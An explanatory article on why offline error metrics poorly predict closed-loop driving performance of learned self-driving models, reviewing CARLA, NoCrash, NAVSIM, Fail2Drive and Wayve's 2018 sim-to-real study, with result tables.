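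To imitate an engineer tuning a model, the team took six design choices, such as network depth or the amount of data, and checked whether the variant with the lowest offline error was also the best driver. Across the two towns, this was true in 10 of 12 cases for thresholded relative error and 6 of 12 for squared error. Picking at random would be right in about 5, counting ties. The relative measure's advantage came entirely from the familiar town, where it was right in all 6 cases and squared error in only 2. In the new town, each was right in 4 of 6. Six cases are too few to show that the relative measure loses its advantage out of distribution, but they give no evidence that the advantage remains.

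Codevilla and colleagues compared two models with similar prediction errors. One was trained on images from the forward camera with a squared loss, and the other on images from three cameras with an absolute loss. In plots over time, both models' steering often strayed from the expert's, and neither was clearly better. The first model crashed in every drive, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. The second completed most of its drives. One mistimed turn can end a drive, but it lasts only a second or two, so it hardly changes the average error over hours of driving.

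### A check on real footage

The team repeated part of the analysis on 1,816 dashcam videos from Berkeley DeepDrive Video (BDDV), a dataset of real driving. They used three existing networks that choose between accelerating, braking, turning left and turning right. The networks' overall accuracy was 78.0%, 81.8% and 83.3%. On straight driving, all three scored between 90.0% and 90.4%. In turns, the weakest scored 32.4% and the other two scored 49.3% and 50.7%.

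An average over all frames therefore hid most of the difference between the networks, as it did on nuScenes. But nobody tested these networks by having them drive, so we can't tell from the BDDV figures whether accuracy in turns predicts how well a network drives on real roads. Codevilla and colleagues expected the weak correlation to hold for real cars, though not necessarily with the same coefficients.

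### Passing offline and leaving the lane

In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues compared the two kinds of test one scenario at a time. They connected two steering models from Udacity's student challenge, Autumn and Chauffeur, to PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. They then randomly generated 50 scenarios with various roads and weather, including rain, snow and fog.

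In the offline test, the models predicted steering angles for images from a drive in which the simulator had computed the correct angles from the shape of the road. A model passed if its average error was below 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test, the model steered the car through the same scenario and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. The road and weather were the same in both tests, so differences in the results come mainly from letting the model steer.

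Offline and driving tests gave different results for Autumn in 44% of the scenarios and for Chauffeur in 34%. In all of these cases, the model passed offline and failed when it drove. In one scenario, the prediction error stayed below 1 degree in every frame, but the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane's centre.

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger version of the experiment, which added a third Udacity model, Komanda, and used 90 scenarios.

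| Model | Passed offline | Passed offline and stayed in lane | Tests disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 53 | 13 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 75 | 18 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 66 | 13 | 60.0% |

In only two of the disagreements, the model failed offline but stayed in its lane, and both times the road was too short for the car to drift far. A model that passed offline had at most a one-in-four chance of staying in its lane.

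The size of the gap depends partly on the 2.5-degree limit. Ul Haq and colleagues derived it from a car that drifts one metre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h, which matches a car travelling in a straight line at 2.5 degrees to the lane. But if the front wheels are turned 2.5 degrees too far for the whole 2.7 seconds, a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase follows a curve and drifts about 4 metres. The offline test was therefore lenient towards steady errors. The team reports that halving the limit changes the counts, but many disagreements remain and offline testing is still more optimistic.

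All three models had also been trained on recordings of real roads in sunny weather, but they were tested on simulated images, sometimes with snow. Each model failed at least 72 of the 90 closed-loop scenarios, so the results are for weak models tested far out of distribution.

The researchers hoped to find conditions in which offline testing could replace testing in simulation. They described each scenario by 32 attributes, such as weather and road type, and searched for rules that predict when the two tests agree. After more than 700 scenarios and around 350 hours of simulation, no rule for agreement was right more than 71% of the time. The rules also differed between models. Autumn's two tests nearly always disagreed on curved roads, while Chauffeur often failed both tests on them.

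### Weighting errors by uncertainty

The 2018 study tested steering in simple towns, and its better measures were less reliable in harder conditions. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 variants of TransFuser, a driving model that uses camera images and, in some variants, lidar. These models controlled speed as well as steering, and drove 36 routes in CARLA that averaged 1.5 kilometres. Neither the routes nor the weather appeared in the training data.

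The closed-loop result was CARLA's Driving Score, which is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. The score's correlation was 0.56 with thresholded relative error but only 0.22 with quantised classification error, the best forward-camera measure of 2018. Part of the drop from 2018 may come from the change of score, but the correlations with the share of completed routes were also poor.

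Aich and colleagues proposed giving more weight to errors in frames where the model is uncertain. To measure uncertainty, they run the network several times on the same image, each time switching off a different random set of its units (a technique called dropout), and calculate the variance u of the outputs. The new measure multiplies each frame's error by u raised to a power γ, averages over the frames, and adds up several such averages with adjustable weights. An error of half a degree therefore counts for much more at a confusing junction than on an ordinary straight road.

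The correlation with the Driving Score rose to 0.69, 0.08 above the best earlier measure. It rose to 0.80 when the team estimated uncertainty from several separately trained networks instead of dropout.

There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. First, the team's measure has a power and weights that can be tuned, and older measures do not. Second, the team created some of the 82 variants by applying dropout at test time, at rates up to 30%. A network with 30% of its units switched off probably drives worse and also gives more scattered outputs, which would favour a measure based on scatter. The team says this way of producing variants is independent of its measure, and the result with separate networks is somewhat reassuring.

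They also tested the measure on small physical vehicles. On a level indoor floor with traffic lights, and with toy robots and dinosaurs crossing the path, the uncertainty-weighted error correlated best with every closed-loop score. Outdoors, a radio-controlled car drove a longer route over uneven ground on a pedestrian plaza. There the uncertainty-weighted error again correlated best with the share of completed routes, but the plain average error of steering and throttle better predicted the Driving Score. Nobody has yet tested the measure on a full-sized car.

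### NAVSIM's score

Another approach is to estimate what would happen if the car followed the model's plan, instead of comparing the model with the human driver. *NAVSIM* (2024) describes a benchmark of this kind, built from 120 hours of real driving, and reports that 143 teams entered its first competition.

The model receives real sensor data from one moment, and optionally from the preceding 1.5 seconds, along with the car's speed, acceleration and a command. It then plans a path for the next four seconds. A simple simulation of the car follows this path on a top-down map, while the other road users move as they did in the recording. The simulated car may drift away from where the human drove, but the model gets no new images and can't change its plan.

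The program scores the result as

score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC, no at-fault collisions, is 0 if the car hits a road user and ½ if it hits a fixed object. DAC, drivable area compliance, is 0 if the car leaves the road. EP, ego progress, is the distance covered along the route divided by the distance a rule-based planner could safely cover. TTC is 1 if the car always keeps a safe time to collision, and C is 1 if acceleration stays comfortable.

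A plan that covers 80% of the safe distance and does everything else correctly scores (4 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.92. The same plan scores 0 if the car leaves the road, however close it stayed to the human's path. Timid driving can still score fairly well under these weights. A car that never moves gets (0 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.58 if nothing is about to hit it.

The benchmark also leaves out easy scenes, where keeping the same speed and heading would score above 0.8. Removing these scenes cut the score of a planner that always does this from 79% to 22%. A network given only ego status and the command scored 65.6%, well below the 83% to 84% for models with cameras and the 94.8% for human drivers.

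To check the score against closed-loop driving, the NAVSIM team ran 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners in the nuPlan simulator. For each of five types of planner, the NAVSIM score correlated more strongly with the closed-loop result than nuPlan's offline score did, which measures distance from the human's path.

That check did not cover distribution shift. The 396 scenarios came from the same filtering procedure as the training and test scenes. nuPlan also gave the planners the true positions of cars and lanes, because it can't produce camera images, so a planner could not fail by misreading a wet road. In the CARLA tests by Aich and colleagues, which used models that had to interpret sensor data and new weather conditions, the NAVSIM score correlated less closely with driving performance than it had in nuPlan. It also correlated less closely than their uncertainty-weighted error did.

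Because NAVSIM scores a single four-second plan, it also cannot measure how errors compound. *BLUE* (2026) therefore uses NAVSIM alongside three closed-loop tests in CARLA, a combination the NAVSIM team recommends.

### Pseudo-simulation

The second version of NAVSIM fills some of the gaps in the first. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) reconstruct each recorded scene in three dimensions and render images in advance from places where the car might be four seconds later. These places lie around the point the human driver reached, every half metre up to two metres to either side and every five metres along the road.

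In the first stage, the model plans from the real images as before, but other vehicles now react to the car. In the second stage, it plans again from each of the artificial views, about 12 per scene. Views closer to the endpoint of its first plan count more. A view at distance d from that endpoint gets the weight exp(−d² / 2σ²), with σ² = 0.1, and the program scales the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose the first plan ends between two views, 0.2 metres from one and 0.3 metres from the other. With distances in metres, the nearer view gets 56% of the weight and the other gets 44%. If the model scores 0.9 on the nearer view and 0.5 on the other, its second-stage score is 0.56 × 0.9 + 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.72. The program multiplies this by the first-stage score, so a model that plans well from the human's position but can't recover from a small drift gets a much lower final score. Each stage uses an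 extended form of the NAVSIM score that also covers red lights, driving direction and lane keeping. A violation doesn't count against the model if the human driver committed it too.

Cao and colleagues compared the result with eight-second closed-loop drives in nuPlan for 83 planners. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. Their method needed about 13 plans per scene, while the closed-loop simulation needed 80. But these planners again received true positions instead of images, so the correlation doesn't show how well the artificial views substitute for real camera images.

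They checked the views separately with Latent TransFuser, a camera-only version of TransFuser trained on real images. It scored 62.3 on real images, 61.0 on artificial images from the same positions, and 44.2 on artificial images from the shifted positions. Its score for recognising road, walkways and vehicles hardly changed between the two artificial sets, falling from 37.6 to 36.9 on a 100-point scale. The model apparently still recognised the road from the shifted positions but planned badly from them. The 17-point drop is a rough measure of the shift that a model's own driving errors can cause, without any change of weather or city.

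Methods on the benchmark's public ranking in March 2026 generally did worse on the second stage. A rule-based planner that receives true positions led the ranking with 56.6 out of 100, and the best model working from sensor data scored 54.5. Researchers still use both versions of NAVSIM, as *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) does.

Pseudo-simulation tests whether a model can recover from a drift of up to two metres. It doesn't test new places, since the scenes all come from nuPlan's four cities. It also covers bad weather less well than the original recordings do, because Cao and colleagues removed scenes where water droplets or lens flare had seriously degraded the images before reconstructing the rest. They do not claim that their score predicts how a real car will drive.

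## CARLA: new towns, new weather and new obstacles in one simulator

On a real road, weather, traffic and place often change together, so it is hard to tell which change made a model fail. In a simulator, researchers can change one and keep the rest the same. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced the simulator that the 2018 offline study used, along with a test that separates the effect of new weather from that of new streets.

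### One town for training and another for testing

The team built two small towns. Town 1 has 2.9 kilometres of road. Town 2 has 1.4 kilometres and uses different textures and 3D models. All training took place in Town 1, in four kinds of weather: clear day, clear sunset, daytime rain, and daytime just after rain. The tests added Town 2 and two new kinds of weather, a cloudy day and soft rain at sunset.

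Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared two ways of training a network to drive. The imitation learner used behaviour cloning on about 14 hours of human driving. Its design came from *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017). The network receives turn commands along with the image, like those in the 2018 study, because the image alone doesn't show where the car should go. The reinforcement learner tried out actions, with no examples to copy, and received a numerical reward that rose with speed and progress and fell with collisions or driving on the sidewalk. It trained for the equivalent of 12 days of driving.

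Each network drove to destinations straight ahead, one turn away, or anywhere in town. The hardest task added other cars and pedestrians. A drive succeeded if the car arrived within the time it would need at 10 km/h. Cars could ignore traffic lights, and a collision did not end the drive. These are the success rates in percent.

| Task | Learner | Nothing new | New weather | New town | Both new |
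|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Imitation | 95 | 98 | 97 | 80 |
| Straight | Reinforcement | 89 | 86 | 74 | 68 |
| One turn | Imitation | 89 | 90 | 59 | 48 |
| One turn | Reinforcement | 34 | 16 | 12 | 20 |
| Anywhere | Imitation | 86 | 84 | 40 | 44 |
| Anywhere | Reinforcement | 14 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Anywhere, with traffic | Imitation | 83 | 82 | 38 | 42 |
| Anywhere, with traffic | Reinforcement | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

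The new town lowered the imitation learner's success rate far more than new weather did. With traffic, the rate fell by 1 percentage point in new weather and by 45 points in the new town. On the harder tasks, the reinforcement learner drove too badly in Town 1 for the same comparison to mean much.

The success rates understate the problem in Town 2, because routes there were less than half as long and a car could succeed even if it hit things. The distance between mistakes is a clearer measure. In traffic, the imitation learner hit a fixed object about every 5.4 kilometres in familiar conditions, every 4.1 kilometres in new weather and every 0.4 kilometres in the new town. It strayed into the opposite lane every 33 kilometres in familiar conditions and every 1.1 kilometres in the new town.

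Weather may still cause problems. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks having trained in four kinds of weather but only one town. The new weather was also quite close to the old. Soft rain at sunset combines two things the networks had already seen separately, and this version of CARLA had no night or snow.

New conditions can sometimes be easier. The team also tested a modular system, in which a network recognised the road and obstacles and hand-written rules controlled the car. With traffic, it completed 77% of drives in familiar conditions and 89% in new weather, because its perception happened to work better in that weather.

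### NoCrash: the effect of traffic

The 2017 test mostly measured lane keeping and turning. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) introduced a stricter test called NoCrash. It kept the two towns but ended a drive and counted it as a failure after any collision above a set force. It used the same routes with no traffic, regular traffic and dense traffic.

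Their own model, CILRS, was a behaviour-cloning network with more layers than the 2017 imitation learner. It learned from 10 hours of driving by an expert program in Town 1. Its success rates in percent were as follows.

| Traffic | Nothing new | New weather | New town | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 96 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 83 | 77 | 49 | 56 |
| Dense | 42 | 47 | 23 | 24 |

Dense traffic cut the success rate by 55 percentage points even in the familiar town and weather. The new town roughly halved the remaining success rate. In dense traffic in the new town, 39% of drives ended in a collision with another vehicle and 15% in a collision with a pedestrian. New weather alone again made little difference.

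In the paper's tests without traffic, CILRS lost 31 points in the new town with familiar weather, but only 7 when both the town and the weather were new. Taken alone, the 7-point loss would suggest that CILRS coped with Town 2 much better than it did. One possible reason for the smaller loss is that the familiar weather includes heavy rain, while the new weather includes nothing worse than soft rain.

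### When more data made driving worse

Codevilla and colleagues also trained CILRS on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. The 10-hour model did best in most conditions, especially new ones and those with dense traffic. In the new town and new weather without traffic, it completed 91% of its drives, compared with 55% for the 100-hour model.

All 100 hours came from the same 2.9 kilometres of road, so the extra hours added many near-copies of common situations and few new ones. The paper calls this dataset bias. The bias also made the car react better to vehicle models and colours that were common in the training data.

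The effect is clearest at traffic lights. On streets without traffic, increasing the training data from 10 to 100 hours reduced the share of traffic lights that the car ran on red from 47% to 27% in familiar conditions. When the town and weather were both new, the same change raised the share from 64% to 78%, an increase that an engineer testing only in Town 1 would have missed.

The results are mixed. In the new town with familiar weather and no traffic, the 100-hour model did slightly better, with 72% against 66%. But training on 10 times as much data from the same streets clearly didn't make up for the lack of data from others.

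Many of the 100-hour model's failures were timeouts rather than crashes. In the condition where it completed 55% of its drives, it ran out of time on another 42%. Codevilla and colleagues found that models trained on more data were more likely to stop and never start again, which they call the inertia problem.

The problem comes from causal confusion, in which a network treats something that accompanies an action as its cause. CILRS receives the car's speed as an input. Suppose the expert waits 30 seconds at a red light. At 10 frames a second, that gives 300 frames with a speed of zero, and the expert presses the throttle only in the last one. A network that never presses the throttle at zero speed gets 299 of the 300 frames right, or 99.7%, without using the image. When it drives, it keeps the car stopped after the light turns green.

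During training, CILRS therefore also had to predict the car's speed from the image, which pushed it to use visual cues such as free road ahead. In the new town and weather without traffic, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90%. In regular traffic it added only 2 percentage points, and some cars still got stuck.

### Two training runs of the same model

A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights and the random order in which it goes through the training examples. Codevilla and colleagues trained CILRS 12 times on the same data with different seeds and found that success in dense traffic could change by up to 42%. When they first trained the image encoder (the part that turns an image into numerical features) on ordinary photographs, the figure fell to 38%. On streets without traffic, this pretraining reduced it from 23% to 4%. The paper calls these figures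 variances in one place and changes in success rate in another, so they are only a rough guide.

Two of the models differed only in their random seed but failed in different ways in the new town and weather. One often rear-ended other cars. The other crashed less but stopped a lot, even when nothing was in the way, and ran out of time.

If a team compares driving models after training each design only once, a 10-point difference between them may come from the seed. Offline error is unlikely to reveal the difference, because it predicted driving performance only weakly in the 2018 study.

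### High scores in familiar towns

*Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) soon reported a reinforcement learner that drove almost perfectly on NoCrash, at every traffic level and in both towns. Of the learner's three versions, the one given the most compact description of the scene did best. A short list of numbers probably differs less between two towns than camera images do, which may partly explain its success.

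Later versions of CARLA added larger towns and staged situations, such as roadworks in the car's lane. Bench2Drive, the benchmark described earlier, uses all of CARLA's towns. But models may train in the same towns and on the same kinds of situation, so the benchmark mostly measures in-distribution driving.

The best-known recent result comes from TransFuser v6, a successor to the TransFuser model that Aich and colleagues used. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) report in *LEAD* that it reached a Driving Score of 95 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, where the previous best was about 87. A small part of the gain came from changing the expert program that produces the training data, and the rest came from more data, more sensors, and changes to the network and its route input.

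The expert program can read the simulator's full state, so it brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van even though the recorded image shows only the van. A network that copies the expert may then learn to brake for vans. Nguyen and colleagues made the expert react only to what the car's sensors could detect, keep larger safety margins, and slow down at night and in heavy rain. The expert scored about the same as before but was easier to imitate.

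TransFuser v6 also changed how the network receives its route. Such models steer towards a target point further along the road, and *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) showed that they use this point as a shortcut to recover from steering errors. This is dangerous when the point lies in the next lane, because the car may head straight for it regardless of traffic. TransFuser v6 receives the previous, current and next target points, and combines them with the camera data earlier in the network.

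With the same amount of training data, the new expert alone raised the Bench2Drive score from 83.6 to 84.9, and the changes to the network and its route input raised it to 89.3. The new expert made more difference on Longest6 v2, a test with routes of about 2 kilometres, where it raised the score from 22.5 to 34.1, and the other changes raised it to 42.1. A larger dataset, a larger image encoder and more sensors then raised the score to 95.2 on Bench2Drive and 62 on Longest6 v2.

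TransFuser v6's Driving Score of 95.2 makes its driving look better than it was, because the metric gives a lot of credit to drives that went wrong. The model completed 86.8% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, while the expert completed 96.6%. A clean drive earns 100 points, so the remaining 13.2% of drives must have averaged about 64 points to produce an overall score of 95.2.

The training towns matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues also tested the model in Town 13, on 20 routes averaging 12.4 kilometres with about 100 staged situations each. The score is the share of the route completed multiplied by an infraction penalty that takes distance into account. A version trained in Town 13 scored 14.65, and a version trained without it scored 4.04. The penalty was about the same for both, but the first completed 72% of the distance and the second only 40%. An older rule-based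 expert scored 58.5, so the routes were hard but much better driving was possible.

### Fail2Drive: the same road with one change

A new town changes many things at once, from the buildings to the shape of the junctions. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests which particular changes a model can't handle. The benchmark, released in April 2026, has 100 pairs of routes in Town 13, with each route about 219 metres long. Both routes in a pair have the same location and surrounding traffic. One uses an ordinary CARLA situation or an open road, and the other adds a single change.

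The changes fall into 17 new classes of scenario, grouped into four categories. The combined score used here is the harmonic mean of the Driving Score (DS) and the success rate (SR), 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR), which is low if either is low. The last column gives the average change in this score for the four strongest models.

| Category | Examples | Change in combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Things the car should ignore | roadworks in another lane, a picture of a child on a bus stop | −4.4% |
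| Unfamiliar things to brake for | a deer instead of a pedestrian, stickers on a stop sign | −7.2% |
| Unfamiliar things to steer around | a badly parked car, roadworks without the usual sign | −33.6% |
| Unfamiliar behaviour | waiting at a blocked road, following people who walk in the lane | −53.6% |

The success rate of the seven learned driving models tested fell by 22.8% on average. The table shows the four strongest models. SimLingo drives from one front camera and can also describe the scene in words. TransFuser++, the version before TransFuser v6, uses a camera and lidar, and HiP-AD uses six cameras. PlanT 2.0 needs no sensors because the simulator gives it the true position of each object.

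| Model | Success, ordinary route (%) | Success, changed route (%) | Drop in percentage points | Relative drop in success | Relative drop in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 | 24.3 | 30.6% | 23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 | 17.4 | 22.2% | 16.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 | 14.0 | 19.8% | 15.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 27.0 | 31.8% | 25.0% |

The 22.8% average is a relative drop. For example, a success rate that falls from 80% to 60% loses 20 percentage points, which is 25% of its starting value. The seven models lost an average of 15.0 percentage points.

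A small drop doesn't show that a model is robust, because a low starting score has less room to fall. Orion, one of the three weaker models, lost only 6 points, but it started at 52.0%. On the changed routes it did worse than any model in the table.

Gerstenecker and colleagues checked that the new routes could be completed by extending a rule-based expert program to handle them. It succeeded on 97.0% of the ordinary routes and 95.3% of the changed ones. The team wrote the new rules with these scenarios in mind, so the result does not show that hand-written rules handle unexpected situations better.

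### How PlanT 2.0 failed with perfect information

PlanT 2.0 had the highest success rate of the seven on ordinary routes and the largest relative drop on changed ones. Its combined score fell from 86.4 to 64.8. It receives a list of objects instead of images, so the drop must come from how it uses that list.

In CARLA's standard roadworks scenario, a large warning sign and a row of cones block the lane, and the car has to change lanes. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones but left the sign in the way, PlanT 2.0's combined score fell from 100 to 0. The model also swerved around roadworks in another lane, and around a single mailbox on the centre line that was not in its path but stood roughly where a cone normally would.

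PlanT 2.0 had apparently learned that cones in a certain arrangement mean a lane change, rather than that a car can't drive through solid objects. In training, the two rules led to the same action nearly every time, so nothing in behaviour cloning favoured the right one. Exact object positions don't help, because an unfamiliar arrangement is also out of distribution.

Models that used sensor data behaved similarly. TransFuser++ scored only 33 on the standard roadworks and 0 without the main warning sign. When the team blocked the lane with large, clearly visible objects that CARLA doesn't normally use as obstacles, none of the four models scored above 23. In one example, the obstacle is obvious in TransFuser++'s lidar data, but the model detected nothing there.

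The results were better when the car only had to brake. The models often responded correctly to deer and zebras, perhaps because of the animals' long legs, but frequently missed or misclassified pigs and crocodiles. Some failures in this category were also fairly mild. SimLingo's stop-sign violation rate rose from 6% to 33% when the signs were partly covered, but it had usually recognised the sign and stopped too far before the line.

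### The blocked road and the painted wall

In one scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales block the entire road, and the car has to stop and wait 60 seconds until the obstacle disappears. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5% of its combined score, the most of any model. TransFuser++ lost the least, at 26.7%, but didn't stop reliably either. In one case it detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to continue at full speed.

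A more extreme version puts a wall across the road. In four out of five cases, the wall shows a full-size photograph of a road, and in the fifth it shows bricks. The combined scores of all four models fell from around 100 to 0. SimLingo treated the photograph as a continuation of the street and reported a vehicle in it. At the brick wall, it tried to change lanes and crashed.

Cameras misled by the picture explain only part of the result. TransFuser++ also uses lidar, which measures the distance to a flat surface whatever is printed on it, and it still did not stop. PlanT 2.0 receives no images, and it failed too. The models' training data contained obstacles to drive around but none that required waiting. A network trained by behaviour cloning has no example to copy in that case, and these models mostly continued along the lane.

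For the wall and the blocked road, however, the ordinary route in the pair is an open road, so the drop reflects the effect of adding a blockage rather than swapping a familiar blockage for an unfamiliar one. The same applies to the pedestrians walking in the lane, where SimLingo's combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7. Some of the 53.6% loss in this category therefore comes from the task being harder. The deer and the stop signs are cleaner comparisons, and the losses there were much smaller.

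### Later scores on Fail2Drive

*BLUE*, from June 2026, adds a small network to SimLingo that decides for each frame whether the model should generate a text description before it acts. The paper lists its results on this test next to those of other recent models.

| Model | Bench2Drive score | Success, ordinary route (%) | Success, changed route (%) | Drop in percentage points | Relative drop in success |
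|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLUE | 90.6 | 84.0 | 59.0 | 25.0 | 29.8% |
| AlignDrive | 89.1 | 75.7 | 62.7 | 13.0 | 17.2% |
| BevAD | 88.1 | 83.3 | 68.7 | 14.6 | 17.6% |
| TransFuser v6 | 95.0 | 93.3 | 70.7 | 22.6 | 24.3% |
| BridgeDrive | 96.3 | 95.0 | 75.0 | 20.0 | 21.1% |

The best success rate on changed routes has risen from 61.1% to 75.0% within months, but models still do worse on these routes than on ordinary ones. BLUE's success rate is about 4 percentage points higher than SimLingo's on changed routes and about 5 points higher on ordinary ones, so its gap between the two is slightly larger. BridgeDrive comes within 2 points of the rule-based expert on ordinary routes but trails it by 20 on changed ones.

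Bench2Drive scores also predict these results poorly. BLUE scored 2.5 points higher than BevAD on Bench2Drive, but its success rate on the changed routes was 9.7 percentage points lower. TransFuser v6 beat BevAD by almost 7 points on Bench2Drive, but on the changed routes its success rate was only 2 percentage points higher and the two models' combined scores were nearly equal.

### Transfer within a single simulator

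All of these results concern transfer within CARLA. Many of the new obstacles in Fail2Drive even come from the same collection of 3D models as the old ones, and other cars follow programmed behaviour in both training and testing. A real street differs from Town 1 in all these respects, so performance could drop more between a simulated town and a real one than it did in any of these tests.

Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in the real world, and they do not claim that their results carry over to real roads. It is almost certainly not sufficient, but it may not be necessary either, because a model trained on real video might fail in CARLA only because the images look artificial. However, if models trained in CARLA can't handle a rearranged construction site in the simulator, there is little reason to expect them to handle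 one on a real street.

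## From a simulator to a real road: Wayve's 2018 lane-following experiment

Engineers call the differences in appearance, physics and behaviour between a simulator and real roads the simulation-to-real gap. In 2018 Wayve, a self-driving start-up from Cambridge in England, tried to overcome it for the simple task of following a lane. *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (Bewley, Rigley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that learned to steer only from simulated examples and then drove a real car for 3 kilometres without a human taking over. This is zero-shot transfer, which means using a model in a new environment without training it on labelled data from that environment. The network also trained on unlabelled real images, so the method is a form of domain adaptation too.

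### Simulated steering and unlabelled real images

The team wrote a program that generated winding country roads, gave each a random surface texture and placed trees and bushes beside it. The simulator could also vary the rain, clouds and time of day, but the team kept these fixed so that the simulated images would be simple and uniform. The network had to learn how the more varied real images corresponded to them.

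An expert program drove these roads. It was given the car's exact distance from the lane's centre and steered back in proportion to it. The team added random noise to the steering, so the recordings also show the car off-centre, along with the right correction. DAVE-2's side cameras served the same purpose. The 60,014 labelled training frames, at 10 images a second, come to about 100 minutes of driving.

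The real-world training data were 57,916 camera images without steering values. The team recorded a human driver's steering for a separate set of 19,141 real images, but used it only to score the networks.

Most of the simulated and real frames show nearly straight driving, so the team sorted the simulated frames into eight groups by steering angle and drew equally from each group during training.

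### Two encoders and one steering network

The model has one image encoder for simulated images and another for real ones. A single steering network calculates the steering from the features that either encoder produces. If both encoders produce similar features for a left-hand bend, the steering network can learn to take the bend from simulated images and then do the same from real ones.

No simulated image shows the same place as a real image, so the training program can't compare their features directly. To get around this, the team added two decoders, one that turns z back into a simulated image and one that turns it into a real-looking image. Passing a simulated image of a bend through the simulation encoder and then the real decoder translates it into a picture of a similar bend on a real road.

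Training minimises a weighted sum of seven losses:

- The reconstruction loss measures how much an image changes when it goes through its own encoder and decoder. It forces z to contain enough information to redraw the scene.
- The cyclic reconstruction loss measures how much an image changes when the network translates it into the other world and back.
- The adversarial loss makes translated images look like genuine ones. It depends on discriminators, extra networks that learn to tell the two apart.
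- The control loss is the absolute difference between the predicted steering and the expert program's steering. Only simulated images have this label.
- The cyclic control loss is the difference between the steering predicted for an image and for its translation.
- The latent reconstruction loss measures how much z changes when the network decodes it into the other world and encodes the result again.
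- The perceptual loss compares an image with its translation using features from VGG, an existing image-recognition network.

The adversarial loss trains a discriminator to score genuine images 1 and translated images 0. If a translated image scores 0.3, it adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the discriminator's loss and (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 to the translator's. The translator can reduce its loss by making more convincing images, and the discriminator then has to improve.

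No single loss is enough to ensure a correct translation. For example, if a network turned every left bend into a right bend, and the reverse translation turned it back, there would be no cyclic reconstruction loss and the images could look real, but the car would steer the wrong way. The perceptual loss discourages this by penalising translations whose content differs from the original.

Bewley and colleagues removed the losses one at a time and measured the steering error on real images. Removing cyclic reconstruction made the error 3.0 times as high, and removing the adversarial loss made it 1.9 times as high. Removing the cyclic control loss made little difference. When the team stopped the control loss from changing the encoders, the error rose by about half, so learning translation and steering together helped. However, these results are all offline, and offline error turned out to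 be a poor predictor of how the car drove.

### Three kilometres on a private road

The first real test took place on a private one-lane country road 250 metres long. The car drove at 10 km/h, with no other vehicles on the road. The team compared the full method with five simpler ones:

- Drive straight keeps the steering wheel centred.
- Direct transfer uses a network trained only on simulated images.
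- Real-to-sim translation turns each camera image into a simulated one and passes it to a network trained in the simulator.
- Sim-to-real translation trains the steering network on simulated images that a translator has made to look real. The car then uses its camera images unchanged.
- Feature alignment uses a discriminator to make the features of real and simulated images similar, without translating the images.

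Steering values run from −1 to 1. The balanced error in the table is the mean of the average errors in the eight steering groups, so that straight driving doesn't dominate it.

| Method | Error, simulated images | Error, real images | Balanced error, real images | Metres per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight | 0.043 | 0.019 | 0.093 | 23 |
| Direct transfer | 0.050 | 0.265 | 0.272 | 9 |
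| Real-to-sim translation | not given | 0.261 | 0.234 | 10 |
| Sim-to-real translation | not given | 0.059 | 0.045 | 28 |
| Feature alignment | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.071 | 15 |
| Full method | 0.017 | 0.081 | 0.087 | none in 3,000 |

Offline and closed-loop tests ranked the methods differently. The full method was the only one that could drive the road, but it came fourth of six on plain error and third on balanced error. Keeping the wheel centred had the lowest plain error. Sim-to-real translation had about half the balanced error of the full method, yet the safety driver had to take over every 28 metres.

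The offline tests could have helped an engineer discard the two worst methods, direct transfer and real-to-sim translation, which ranked last on both error measures and in the driving test. Balanced error also ranked the five simpler methods in nearly the same order as the driving test, with only drive straight and feature alignment swapped. But the method with the lowest balanced error was not the one that drove best.

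The full method's offline error may be high because it learned from a simulated car that kept drifting and correcting. It may steer back harder than a human would, which counts as an error on a recording but keeps a real car in its lane. That can't be the whole explanation, since the sim-to-real baseline learned from the same kind of simulated steering.

The team stopped each of the five simpler methods after a single 250-metre run, so their distances between takeovers are rough. But the difference between about nine takeovers in 250 metres and none in 3 kilometres is far too large to be luck.

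### Cambridge side streets

The team then built a simulated town with buildings, trees and parked cars. Its layout resembled the streets of suburban Cambridge, but it looked like a cartoon. After training on this town and on unlabelled images of real streets, the network followed the lane on minor public roads in Cambridge in sun, cloud and rain. The team tested only when there was no other traffic.

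Bewley and colleagues give no distances or takeover counts for these drives, so the drives show that the method can work on a public street, but not how often it works or whether rain made the driving worse. Their main observation was that the car usually drove well if, and only if, the image translation was correct. For example, the safety driver had to intervene when the network translated a parked car into a piece of footpath.

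### How far the result generalises

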